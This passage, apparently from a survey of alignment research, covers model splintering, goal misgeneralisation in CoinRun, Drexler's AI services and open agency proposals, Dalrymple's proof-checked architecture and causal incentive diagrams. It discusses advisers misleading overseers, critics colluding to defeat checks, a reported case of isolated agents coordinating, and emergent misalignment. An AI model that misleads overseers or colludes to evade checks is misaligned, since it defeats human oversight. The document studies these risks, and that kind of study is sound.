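where F is a list of features, E is the set of environments in which the model is valid, and Q gives the probability of some features given others. For a gas, F might contain pressure, volume and temperature, E the ordinary conditions under which the ideal gas law holds, and Q the law itself. A better model M* may have more features. A map q takes each of its environments back to the old model by forgetting the extra detail. A new reward function R* is a legitimate translation of the old one, R, if

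R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every environment e that the old model covered.

Often many translations pass this test. In Armstrong's example, which he took from Yudkowsky, an AI sorts objects that are either red, smooth, dark cubes or blue, furry, glowing eggs. It began with a reward of 1 for each red object. Once its model includes texture, shape and glow as well as colour, any rule of the form

α × red + β × smooth + γ × cube + δ × dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1

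gives the same rewards as before. Then somebody hands it a furry red cube.

| Object | Reward for red | Reward for smooth | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary red cube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blue egg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Furry red cube | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

The reward function has splintered because translations that used to agree now disagree, sometimes severely. For example, weights of −1 on red, 1 on cube and ½ on each of the other features also fit all the ordinary objects, but would give the AI a negative reward for a red egg.

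Armstrong's definition allows only translations that are simple to describe. Without this restriction, "count every red object except this one" would also qualify, and every new object would splinter every reward. He concedes that "simply" is one of several weaselly terms in his definition. Three years earlier, he and Mindermann had shown that simplicity is of little help in determining what people want. The definition relies less on simplicity, because the training labels already fix the reward for familiar cases.

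The formalism was meant to help an AI recognize when to be careful. Designers had proposed various cautious agents, but Armstrong thought they had no good way to decide when an agent should be cautious, or how cautious. An AI that checked for splintering could ask people for guidance, or hold back, when its goal became ambiguous. It would have to compare each new model with the one it had in training. Otherwise, if it updated in stages, it might apply "count red" to the wider world before it had noticed shape, and never discover that "count cubes" had fitted the training data just as well.

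Hardly anyone seems to have used this mathematics. Armstrong recast it as category theory in four further posts, three of which received no comments. He told AXRP in 2022 that he did not know whether it was useful except as a thinking tool. It mainly reassured him that any change of concepts, however strange, could be expressed in one framework. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023), which reports this research's best-known experiment, uses another group's definitions.

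### Finding the right candidate

In the interview Armstrong described concept extrapolation as the centre of AI alignment. An AI becomes more capable partly by improving its model of the world, and a goal defined in the old model then has to be carried over to the new one. He thought people had managed this before. One of his favourite examples was the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the phrase did not intend that result, but he considered the path fairly direct.

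His plan had two stages. The AI would first generate several candidates for what its goal might mean in the new situation, and then choose among them or compromise. The harder task was making sure the list included a good candidate. If an AI trained on videos of happy people identifies both producing more such videos and making people happy as possible goals, most of the problem is already solved. Many people assumed that the second stage was harder and that he meant to solve it by asking a human, which he called a stopgap for present systems.

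He was fairly hopeful about that example. "Make more videos" will always fit the training data best. But an AI with a decent model of the world would know that the videos show people, and he expected "make people happy" to be among the next simplest explanations, far ahead of anything about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

For the second stage, he suggested combining the candidates so that each has diminishing returns, for instance by adding their logarithms. If an AI had ten units of effort to divide between videos and people, an even split would score higher (ln 5 + ln 5, or about 3.2) than a nine-to-one split (ln 9 + ln 1, or about 2.2). People would get a good deal of what they wanted, along with some unnecessary videos.

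Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Armstrong on candidate extrapolations that are exact opposites. Filan wants his bank balance to go up, but under a perverse extrapolation he might want it to go down once some public record reaches a certain length. No compromise could satisfy both extrapolations. Armstrong answered that nothing in Filan's preferences hints at a reversal, and that each strange extrapolation usually has an equally strange one in the other direction, so the two cancel. Filan pointed out that averaging a preference with its opposite also gives zero. Armstrong then appealed to a prior, a starting assumption that values don't flip for no reason, supported by what people say about how their preferences should change. As he acknowledged, concept extrapolation therefore still needs normative assumptions of the kind his 2017 theorem requires, although almost everybody would grant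 "don't reverse without a reason".

### From FHI to Aligned AI

Armstrong's last fellowship at FHI ran from 2020 to 2022, according to ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong*, a directory entry for journalists. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* dates the company's launch to February 2022 and describes it as a benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Gorman became its chief executive and Armstrong its chief technology officer. Gorman had also done research at Oxford and, according to Fortune (2023), was living in San Francisco when she met Armstrong.

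In the discussion under *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, Armstrong said the problem seemed central to alignment in a way his earlier topics had not, so one mistake would not make all the work useless. His success in producing the key concepts also suggested to him that it was ripe for progress. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, a public question session that March, the company called value extrapolation "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". The decision to make it a business came more from Gorman. She used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building, and he would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and the like would build it in. "But what about everybody else?" she would reply. She also hoped a company could recruit talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and give the money away.

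All of these reasons would have applied to a healthy FHI. The hiring freeze may still have contributed, because it would have prevented FHI from assembling the substantial team Gorman wanted.

The founders planned to begin with "alignment as a service" for limited AI systems. They reasoned that companies would pay for algorithms that become conservative and ask for guidance in unfamiliar situations. They compared the eventual product to bridge design software, which engineers buy without any law requiring it because they don't want their bridges to collapse. When a reader asked whether the company could align a language model with 20 billion parameters, and at what price, Armstrong told the reader to contact Gorman.

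Other readers doubted that anything had changed. One liked the idea of a business but complained that people had disputed the underlying approach for years and that the announcement did not explain what was new. Another asked how the company would know when it had succeeded. Armstrong answered that NASA had good grounds to expect a successful moon landing before it happened, from theory, tests of the parts and plans for likely contingencies. He wanted value extrapolation to succeed wherever it could be tested completely, to have strong theory behind it for extreme cases, and to survive determined attempts to break it. The reader reasonably thought that alignment researchers were already aiming for most of this.

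The most searching objection came in the question session. Suppose people train an AI in an empty room with a chessboard, and it learns perfectly which arrangements they prefer. When it leaves the room, almost everything people care about is missing from its training data. Armstrong replied that an AI which knows how fragile human values are would behave much more cautiously. The reader then asked whether the AI would have to list every possible human value. This is again the problem of finding the right candidate, and caution can't fully solve it, because an AI can't be careful about something that none of its candidates includes.

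### Faces with the wrong caption

The company's first experiments used images, which Armstrong considered the simplest non-trivial case and which had possible commercial uses. In the labelled data for its benchmark, every smiling face is captioned "happy" and every unsmiling face "sad", so a classifier can label every image correctly by reading the caption and ignoring the face. The algorithm then receives unlabelled images in which the captions may not match the faces, and it should produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for captions.

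*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, a paper from 2023 on methods of this kind, offers a convenient measure of the difficulty. Let h* be the correct rule and h a misleading one, such as "read the caption". The spurious ratio is

r = the proportion of cases in which h(x) = h*(x)

If 50 of 1,000 labelled faces had the wrong caption, r would be 0.95, and an ordinary classifier could learn from those 50 that captions are sometimes wrong. In the company's labelled data r is 1, meaning every caption is correct, so more labelled data of the same kind would not help.

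While working on the images, Armstrong realised that the new data determines which candidate rules are worth considering, and he said he had never thought of it that way before. Suppose a program is given pictures of one digit above another, in which a zero always sits above a zero and a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the program could treat each curve of each digit as a feature, so there are hundreds of possible rules. The useful distinction is between top and bottom if the unlabelled pictures contain zeros above ones, but it is a different one if they contain digits whose left and right halves don't match.

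Other researchers were working on the same problem. Lee and colleagues, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a set of hypotheses that all fit the labelled data but give different answers on the new data, then pick one using a little extra information, such as a few labels. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) reports that a method based on disagreement between models can work even when the misleading feature always matches the label, where all the earlier methods it examined failed. However, a 2023 paper found that results depend heavily on the combination of unlabelled data and learning algorithm. The second-best choice could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and generating more hypotheses did not fix this.

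### The agent that ran past the coin

The company then moved from images to agents. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the far left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin on the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues used the game to test which goal an agent had learned. They trained an agent on the ordinary game, where getting the coin and going right always earned the same reward, and then moved the coin. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

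Armstrong and colleagues trained their standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their own algorithm, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), started with information from that training about which situations were rewarded. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. By comparing the new images with the old ones, it produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin.

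A "prudent" version of the agent maximised the average of the two candidates. For the other version, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the one with the coin. That agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, with the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 fresh levels and compared them with a crude program that switched at random among three rightward moves.

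| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Crude program | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The crude program's high score shows how often an agent picks up the coin just by passing it. The standard agent beat that score by 3.63 points and the best ACE agent beat it by 16.20, which Armstrong and colleagues describe as a more than four-fold improvement. In a direct comparison, the ACE agent got the coin in about a fifth more levels than the standard agent. The best evidence that the ACE agent's goal had changed comes from a level in which the coin lies behind the agent. The standard agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever, while the ACE agent turns back.

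*CoinRun* claims in its abstract that the agent solves the challenge without new reward information in the new environment. That is true of the prudent agent, but the headline figure of 71.70 per cent depends on a person having picked the right goal. The ACE agent also missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Di Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that dies or gets stuck from one that survives and pursues the wrong goal, but counting coins doesn't show which happened. Training another agent with the true reward on randomly placed coins would have shown how much improvement was still possible.

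Aligned AI announced the result in September 2023 as a groundbreaking advance and said it was the first to surpass CoinRun, by teaching an AI to "think" in human-like concepts. In Fortune, Kahn (2023) called it potentially important "if it holds up". Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment. The paper gives limited help with repeating it, because it describes ACE as proprietary and does not explain how the algorithm forms its two candidates.

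Two years later, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published a paper devoted to the method, *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Oliver Daniels had worked on the CoinRun experiment and helped answer questions for the company in 2022. Disagreement has to be selective because two good candidates should still agree on most things. A caption-reader and a face-reader should give the same answer for a smiling face marked "happy". If an algorithm made them differ everywhere, one would be the reverse of the other.

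Meanwhile, the company sold, or tried to sell, products with more immediate uses, some way from the problem of applying human values in unfamiliar situations. By its own account, Aligned AI released the first open-source program for screening prompts meant to trick ChatGPT, and won a prize in 2023 for EquitAI, which keeps a language model's text free of gender bias. The 2025 paper, which appears to be the company's latest published research, still listed Armstrong and Gorman at the company. There is little public information about how its business is doing in 2026.

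### The same failure under other names

Most researchers who study this failure in agents call it goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong and colleagues adopted a definition from Di Langosco's group that uses an intended reward R and another reward R′. An agent misgeneralises if it behaves as if it is maximising R′ both in training and afterwards, but this looks the same as maximising R only in training. The idea is very close to value splintering, but its definition does not use features, environments or maps between models, and the agent's concepts need not change.

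It probably did not come from Armstrong. The 2021 paper appeared a year after his post, but the clearest borrowing went the other way, when his company adopted the other group's test and definition. Rohin Shah is a more direct link. He summarised the post for a newsletter in 2020, said splintering could be a fruitful approach, and later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the CoinRun failure. So Shah knew the old term when he helped establish the new one, although this doesn't show that the later work depended on it.

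A much simpler remedy is to vary the coin's position during training. When Di Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in more of the training levels, the agent ignored it less often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level. This is a better solution than ACE for CoinRun, but it works only if the designer knows which coincidence to break, and Armstrong's project was about coincidences nobody has noticed.

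The same limit applies to recent work on language models. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which only favourable reviews mentioned the ambiance. The model learned this shortcut and did badly on reviews that reversed the pattern. It recovered most of the lost accuracy when the training prompt explicitly told it to rely on ambiance and the test prompt did not, but someone had to know about the shortcut to write that training prompt. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses the same reviews, with 4,279 test cases that break the pattern, so the problem of learned shortcuts was still current in June 2026.

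Work on model splintering thus continues mainly through other people, who study the problem under other names and with their own methods. The direct continuation is ACE, which has the same author and aim but does not use the 2020 mathematics. Armstrong has also moved towards the field's vocabulary. In early 2025 he and Gorman posted *Go home GPT-4o, you're drunk*, on emergent misalignment, in which a language model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. They explained it as lowered inhibitions. That July, *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of preventing this and similar failures with only a small amount of alignment data, and found a consistent trade-off between what the model learned to do and how well it stayed aligned.

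## AI as a set of services, and the open agency proposals that followed

Armstrong's papers on oracles, shutdown and changing concepts usually concern one powerful AI system with one goal. Eric Drexler doubted that advanced AI had to take that form. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a book-length FHI report, he argued that a large collection of AI services could do everything people might want from a superintelligent agent. Each service would perform a bounded task, such as translating a document or testing a design, and some would build new services on request.

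Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He had presented it that January at a workshop in Puerto Rico. In his slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

### General intelligence without a general agent

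Drexler's argument begins with AI research. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", which later writers usually imagined as one agent rewriting its own program. Drexler pointed out that AI research consists of many separate tasks, including inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks and designing chips, and that none of them requires competence at everything. If AI can eventually automate any human task, it can automate each of these. Research then speeds up as AI takes over more of it, without any single system modifying itself.

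Taken far enough, this process could supply a system for any task people ask for. Drexler counted that as general intelligence because the collection as a whole can keep gaining abilities. The process could also produce a self-improving agent, but he saw little reason to want one. Such an agent would have to contain the equivalent of an entire research department and also do its other work.

He also distinguished learning from competence. People learn while they work, but a developer can train an AI system, stop the training and release a fixed copy. Self-driving cars can send records of millions of miles of driving to a central laboratory, which trains a new version and tests it before any car receives it. The car doesn't have to learn on the road, so it won't change in ways nobody has tested.

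Translation was Drexler's main example of a service that could be extremely capable and still safe. A very good translator would know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but it would only turn one text into another. The instrumental convergence thesis hardly applies here, because a system that has to finish one sentence with a fixed amount of computing gains nothing by gathering resources or protecting itself. A narrow subject is not enough for safety, because the task also needs limits on time and resources. Drexler recalled a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, that a machine told to play the best possible chess might convert everything within reach into chess computers.

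Drexler thought that training would reinforce these limits. Developers prefer systems that do good work cheaply, and a component that used computing power on anything but its task would score worse. He wrote that such components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". This argument holds only while using extra resources lowers a system's score overall. If a service is scored on profit, training rewards it for acquiring more resources, and Drexler himself warned that autonomous companies pursuing unconstrained profit could create enormous risks.

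He did not claim that a world of AI services would be safe by default. Anyone with access to the services could use them to build a dangerous agent, and he expected that somebody would do so unless others prevented it. People could also use them for crime, or to make products that are bad for their customers and hard to resist. Even harmless services might collectively gather resources and resist removal, much as an economy does, because the ones that earn money survive. He hoped that very capable services would exist before anyone built a dangerous agent, and that people could use them for defence.

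### How services would build a flood barrier

Suppose a port city wants a barrier against storm surges. In Drexler's scheme, a conversational service would first talk to the city's engineers and turn their wishes into technical requirements, such as stopping a four-metre surge, letting ships through and costing less than £2 billion. The rest of the work would then go to separate systems and people:

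| Stage | Who does it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Several AI systems with different training | A dozen designs, with costs and schedules |
| Criticising | Other AI systems, each looking for particular faults | Reports on storms, shipping, wildlife and cost |
| Choosing | The city's engineers and elected council | One design, perhaps with changes |
| Executing | Separate systems for ordering, building and inspection | Finished parts, checked against the design |

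The proposing systems would generate designs, simulate them, score them against the requirements and try again. They could store good solutions in a shared library for other projects. One critic might be a model of human approval and disapproval, trained on law, news, history and fiction. If a cheap design would flood a village upstream, this model would predict objections even if the requirements didn't mention the village.

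The council's part is slow, but Drexler saw it as part of designing the barrier, not as a concession to safety. The city wants a barrier that suits its residents, so it has to find out what they prefer. Each system that carries out the work gets a budget, a deadline and a limited job. No system has the goal of keeping the city dry forever, because that goal could give it a reason to take permanent control of the river.

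The proposing systems could still mislead the council in order to get their designs built. Drexler's remedy was to change what they are rewarded for. Suppose a design would prevent £10 billion of damage. The council has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it after a frank description and a 90 per cent chance after one that hides how long the port would have to close. If the adviser's reward depends on what actually happens, its expected score is

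P(council accepts) × benefit

which is 5 for the frank description and 9 for the misleading one. If the reward is the benefit on the condition that the council accepts, the score is 10 either way, so the adviser gains nothing by misleading anyone.

This removes an incentive much as Armstrong's counterfactual oracle does, and it has a similar weakness. Nobody can observe the benefit of a design that the council rejects, so the developers would have to estimate it from simulations. Drexler also conceded that the market might undo the remedy, because if companies compete to sell AI advisers, the most popular ones may be those that tell clients what they want to hear.

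### Would agents win anyway?

The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that AI tools tend to turn into agents. An AI that only recommends share trades has to wait for somebody to read its advice, so a firm whose AI trades by itself has an advantage. Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how to spend their computing time.

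Drexler responds to both points in his report. He agreed that AI would take direct control where speed decides the outcome, as in trading or missile guidance. Strategic decisions allow more time and carry higher stakes, so leaders could ask AI systems for options and still make the choice themselves. They could also approve fast responses in advance, as American nuclear strategy does. Choosing data and experiments is research, which services can do inside a laboratory without acting on the outside world. People could set the goals of that research and monitor its products without approving every step.

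The answer about strategy is the weaker of the two. If an AI's advice is nearly always better than a leader's own judgement, a leader who overrules it will tend to lose to a rival who doesn't, and one who never overrules it has authority only in name. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* reviews Drexler's model and the pressures towards agents but leaves the matter open, suggesting different strategies depending on whether agency and power-seeking turn out to be the default.

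The AI researcher Richard Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions. His main objection is that an integrated system is likely to outperform one assembled from parts. In the flood barrier example, a single system that understood tides, steel and local politics could notice that a small change to the gates would satisfy the fishermen, while a collection of specialists might never combine those facts.

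Drexler replied to this kind of argument in the report. He wrote that an integrated system still has to do all the same work, and that combining the work in one system makes it harder to inspect without making it simpler. A comprehensive set of services would include some that coordinate the others, so the user might see a single assistant. Developers could also test and replace each component separately, and compare its answers with those of a competing component. His reply shows that services could match an integrated system's range, but not that they could match its quality. That depends on whether training one system on everything makes it better at each task.

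Other critics argued that either Drexler's separate services are too narrow to do the most valuable work, or at least one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Drexler's counterexample is translation, because a translator can have very broad knowledge and still do a bounded job. But designing a new technology requires long chains of planning, and a system that plans well for one purpose may be easy to redirect to another. This disagreement is about whether a system that becomes very good at open-ended problems also acquires goals, and the 2019 report could not offer an experiment to settle it.

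### Could the services collude?

If the critics secretly cooperated with the proposers, the city's checks would be worthless. Armstrong had suggested questioning several isolated oracles. Drexler went further and listed the conditions that help or hinder collusion. It is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly, can see each other's actions, and know that they are all in the same position. Many different systems would find it hardest to collude if each acted once without seeing most of the others' actions and a single defector could expose the plot.

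For example, suppose a proposer hides a flaw in the barrier's gates and each critic has an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing it. One critic would miss the flaw 70 per cent of the time. Ten critics would all miss it with probability

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

or about 3 per cent of the time. If the ten critics are copies that make the same mistakes, though, the figure stays at 70 per cent.

Drexler thought the conditions that make collusion harder would come about naturally, because varied proposers give better answers, varied critics find more faults, and a fixed system that starts each problem without memories is easy to build. He also considered a worst case in which isolated superintelligent systems deduce that others like themselves exist and decide to cooperate without communicating. He argued that systems that clever would also deduce that the group includes differently built critics with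 opposing roles, and would see that deception was too risky.

Drexler cited Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who had observed that the case for inevitable collusion relies on many unstated assumptions. That was a fair point in 2019, but it puts the burden of proof on those who expect collusion. Drexler's case also relies on an assumption, that developers will find diverse systems that retain little memory more useful than systems that are similar to one another, remember and communicate.

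### What language models changed

Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence* came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. His 2023 review compares most of the report's sections with what had happened since. He thought the abstract model had held up well, even though the technology was unlike anything he had expected.

Several of his claims looked more plausible than before. Language models learn a great deal by predicting text, without acting in the world, which supports his separation of learning from action. Developers were using language models to generate training data for other language models, an early case of AI automating AI research. The models could also predict what people approve of, as he had proposed AI critics should do. He noted that an AI that consulted such a model would learn that people object to happiness achieved by forcible brain surgery.

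Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. Ngo's objection had therefore been largely right about training. Drexler replied that a general model is also easy to adapt to a narrow role, through further training or just instructions.

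He also admitted that general agents now seemed easier to build than he had thought, and that somebody would probably build them despite their reduced value. A language model has no fixed goal, but it can play a character who has one, and it could readily act out the worst kind of agent if prompted to. He expected the greatest danger to come from people misusing AI.

Drexler's revised proposal is the open agency model, where "agency" means an organisation that does things for clients, something like a travel agency. As Drexler describes it, generative models respond to a prompt with a variety of plans, most of which people discard. Other models help compare the plans, and task-focused agents carry out the chosen one in small steps while independent systems monitor the results. The flood barrier would go through the same four stages as before.

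The open agency model makes an important change from the 2019 account by defining roles without specifying which systems fill them. One large model could in principle act as proposer, critic and builder in separate runs. This fits language models far better than the 2019 account does, but it loses some of the protection, because a system that is only assigned to write plans is less confined than one that can do nothing else.

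Drexler expected the arrangement to make imperfect alignment techniques more effective. A goal in a prompt is easy to change, whereas an agent might resist changes to a goal of its own. A plan that one system passes to another has to be written down, so people can read it and reject it if it is badly explained.

One reader's comment under *The Open Agency Model* disputed its claim about changing goals, pointing out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all have many parts, yet their goals can be very hard to change. The commenter added that a system of well-behaved components can still drift toward outcomes nobody wants, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. Drexler had made a similar point in 2019 about services that gather resources collectively, so the comment is more a reason to study particular designs than a refutation. It does mean that splitting up a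 task is not enough to keep the whole system under control.

### Dalrymple's architecture and its proofs

David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", adapted the idea in 2022 while working at FHI alongside Drexler. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he proposed adding mathematical proof to it. According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, AI systems just short of AGI would help build a detailed simulation of the world. People would then train another AI inside the simulation and formally verify that it respected their broad preferences and avoided catastrophes.

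The design has three main parts. A world model predicts the effects of an action and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A formal specification defines mathematically which outcomes are unacceptable. A planner looks for a course of action and must supply a proof that, according to the world model, the plan satisfies the specification. A small, trusted program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the planner.

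The finished flood barrier offers a simple case. Suppose an AI controls pumps that keep the water behind the barrier near a target level. Let x be the water's distance from the target in centimetres, and let the world model be

x′ = 0.8x + w

where x′ is the distance a minute later and w is the effect of the waves, which is never more than 2 centimetres in either direction. The specification is that the water must stay within 10 centimetres of the target. If it is within 10 centimetres now, then a minute later it is at most

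0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10

centimetres away. The same step applies to every later minute, so water that starts within the limit never leaves it. This one line covers every possible sequence of waves, which no amount of testing could do. Finding such an argument for a complicated system may be very hard, but checking it is much easier, and that is why Dalrymple wanted AI to do the finding.

The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If a storm makes w as large as 5, the water can end up 13 centimetres from the target although there is no mistake in the proof. Harm to people is also much harder to specify than a water level. One partial answer is to compare a plan with doing nothing, by requiring that

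P(harm if the system acts) ≤ P(harm if it does nothing) + ε

for some very small ε. But somebody still has to define harm and model how people will respond, and for plans that affect a whole society this is probably the hardest part of the design.

Dalrymple took the division of labour from Drexler. One system makes predictions, people supply the goals, another system plans, and a plan must pass an independent check before anyone carries it out. They differ on how to check plans. Drexler relied on variety and competition among critics, and argued that a task can have clear limits without a formal specification. In his scheme a bad plan may get through, but the damage should be limited because the steps are small and people are watching. Dalrymple wanted to rule out catastrophic plans beforehand, which would give much stronger protection if it worked, but requires a description of the world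 that nobody yet knows how to write.

Drexler had in mind a continuing supply of ordinary projects, while Dalrymple hoped to build one AI system that would help humanity end the period of greatest danger from AI. After discussing the plan with Dalrymple, other researchers wrote *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* in 2023 because they thought the existing public explanations were insufficient. They acknowledged that the plan might seem extremely ambitious.

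*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) turned the approach into a wider research programme. Dalrymple wrote it with a large group that included Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, who had studied what behaviour reveals about preferences, and Yoshua Bengio, who later proposed Scientist AI. They call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that can produce a checkable proof connecting the model and the specification. This definition does not require Drexler's competing critics, so by 2024 the approach relied mostly on the part that Dalrymple had added.

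### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research, hired Dalrymple to pursue the idea. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the programme's budget at £59 million. Work began in mid-2024 in three areas: mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. An earlier ARIA page quotes Dalrymple as aiming to use general-purpose AI to build specialised systems with safety guarantees for high-risk settings. This is close to Drexler's view that powerful AI should be used in development, to make bounded products.

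The programme was also supposed to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an action through after verifying it. Neither part of the plan survived in its original form. In November 2025 ARIA announced that it was abandoning the main machine-learning stage. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the latest AI models had all been more capable than he expected, so ordinary commercial development would probably supply most of the skills he had meant to pay for. By then he thought he would probably reject every applicant, and when a colleague asked why they didn't just stop, he quickly agreed.

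ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to the mathematical tools. It later cancelled the second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus. ARIA had originally planned to show that, for dangerous uses, a guarded system could replace open access to a general chatbot. It concluded that this plan had depended on developers keeping high-risk AI from the public, and that they had not done so.

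According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), Dalrymple handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years as programme director, and he remains a technical adviser. Ammann had helped run the programme from the start. ARIA normally appoints its directors for three years, so the handover alone is not evidence of trouble.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, and therefore focuses on making society more resilient. The new aim is an open-source toolkit with which "fleets of AI agents" can write software and prove that it is correct. Existing proof software was made for people, who work slowly and one at a time. Ammann wants many agents to explore different proofs in parallel, and she wants a database that accepts a theorem only after checking it. People would concentrate on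 the specifications, since a program can be proved to meet its specification and still do the wrong thing.

The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified places where guaranteed AI could help. There is good evidence from before ARIA's work that the cybersecurity aim is achievable on a small scale, because an American programme put verified software on a helicopter and it held up when experts tried to break in. As of May 2026 the tools were fully funded and still under development, and the programme was due to finish at the end of 2027.

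Dalrymple still describes Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture. The revised programme is much narrower than his 2022 proposal, because verifying the software that an AI writes is far easier than verifying what the AI will do in the world. But it could still make Drexler's kind of checking more reliable. At least for questions that have a mathematical answer, a proof checker can serve as a critic that nobody can manipulate or collude with.

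### The 2019 forecast in 2026

Drexler thought in 2019 that the practical incentives to build general agents were surprisingly weak. He was wrong, or at least early, because AI companies now compete to build general agents that work for long periods with little supervision. Ammann cites a test in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program by itself, a job that would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. Drexler could fairly answer that this is still a bounded task with a clear end. But the same system both planned and did the work, and he had expected developers to see good reasons for separating the two.

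Drexler predicted more accurately how people would use such systems. Companies often run many cooperating instances of an agent, with one dividing up a job and others writing, testing or reviewing parts of it. ARIA's fleets of agents are based on the same arrangement. Researchers at Google DeepMind have also begun to study the safety of groups of agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) considers markets in which AI agents trade with one another, and warns that such markets are likely to develop without planning and be closely tied to the human economy. *Distributional AGI Safety*, which several of the same researchers published that December, considers the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. This is very close to Drexler's picture of general intelligence as a property of many services. The paper proposes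 controlled markets with audits, reputations and limits on contact with the outside world.

Drexler himself has continued to develop that picture. His affiliation on the open agency post is listed as the Centre for the Governance of AI, still described as being at the University of Oxford, although the group had left FHI in 2021. Since FHI closed, he has written mainly in his own newsletter, *AI Prospects*.

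Drexler's argument about collusion has held up less well than the rest. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated AI agents had coordinated with one another. His argument applied only to systems that differ from each other, keep no memories and have few chances to communicate, so it didn't rule this out. In his 2023 review he noted that memory and communication were "strictly optional" for language models. Developers have tended to choose both, because agents need memory to work on a project for weeks and need to exchange messages to divide up a job. Developers also often fill every role with copies of one model, which is cheaper than training several but would make the flood barrier's ten critics copies of the system that designed it.

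## Causal analysis of what an AI system has reason to do

Drexler changed an adviser's reward so that it would gain nothing by misleading a city council, and Armstrong did something similar for oracles and for the robot with the wristbands. But each first had to notice the incentive. Tom Everitt at DeepMind, Ryan Carey at FHI and their colleagues developed a way to find such incentives from a causal influence diagram, a drawing of the system and its surroundings. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain in a post for other alignment researchers that the method doesn't require a full understanding of how the system works inside.

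### Three kinds of node and four incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on the method, builds its diagrams from three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes, a utility node is a quantity it tries to maximize, and chance nodes are everything else, including facts the agent cannot observe. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the first node's value when it chooses. Analysts had long used diagrams of this kind, called influence diagrams, to help people make decisions. Everitt and colleagues used them to predict what a machine would do if training made it as good as possible at its objective.

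They define four incentives that an agent can have concerning a variable X, each with a test that needs only the diagram:

| Incentive | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could earn more if it knew X before deciding | X would tell the agent something about its utility that its other observations don't |
| Response incentive | Every best policy changes its decision in response to some change in X | Arrows lead from X to the decision through an observation worth using |
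| Value of control | The agent could earn more if it could set X itself | Arrows lead from X to the utility, leaving out observations not worth using |
| Instrumental control incentive | The agent's influence on X makes a difference to its utility | Arrows lead from the decision through X to the utility |

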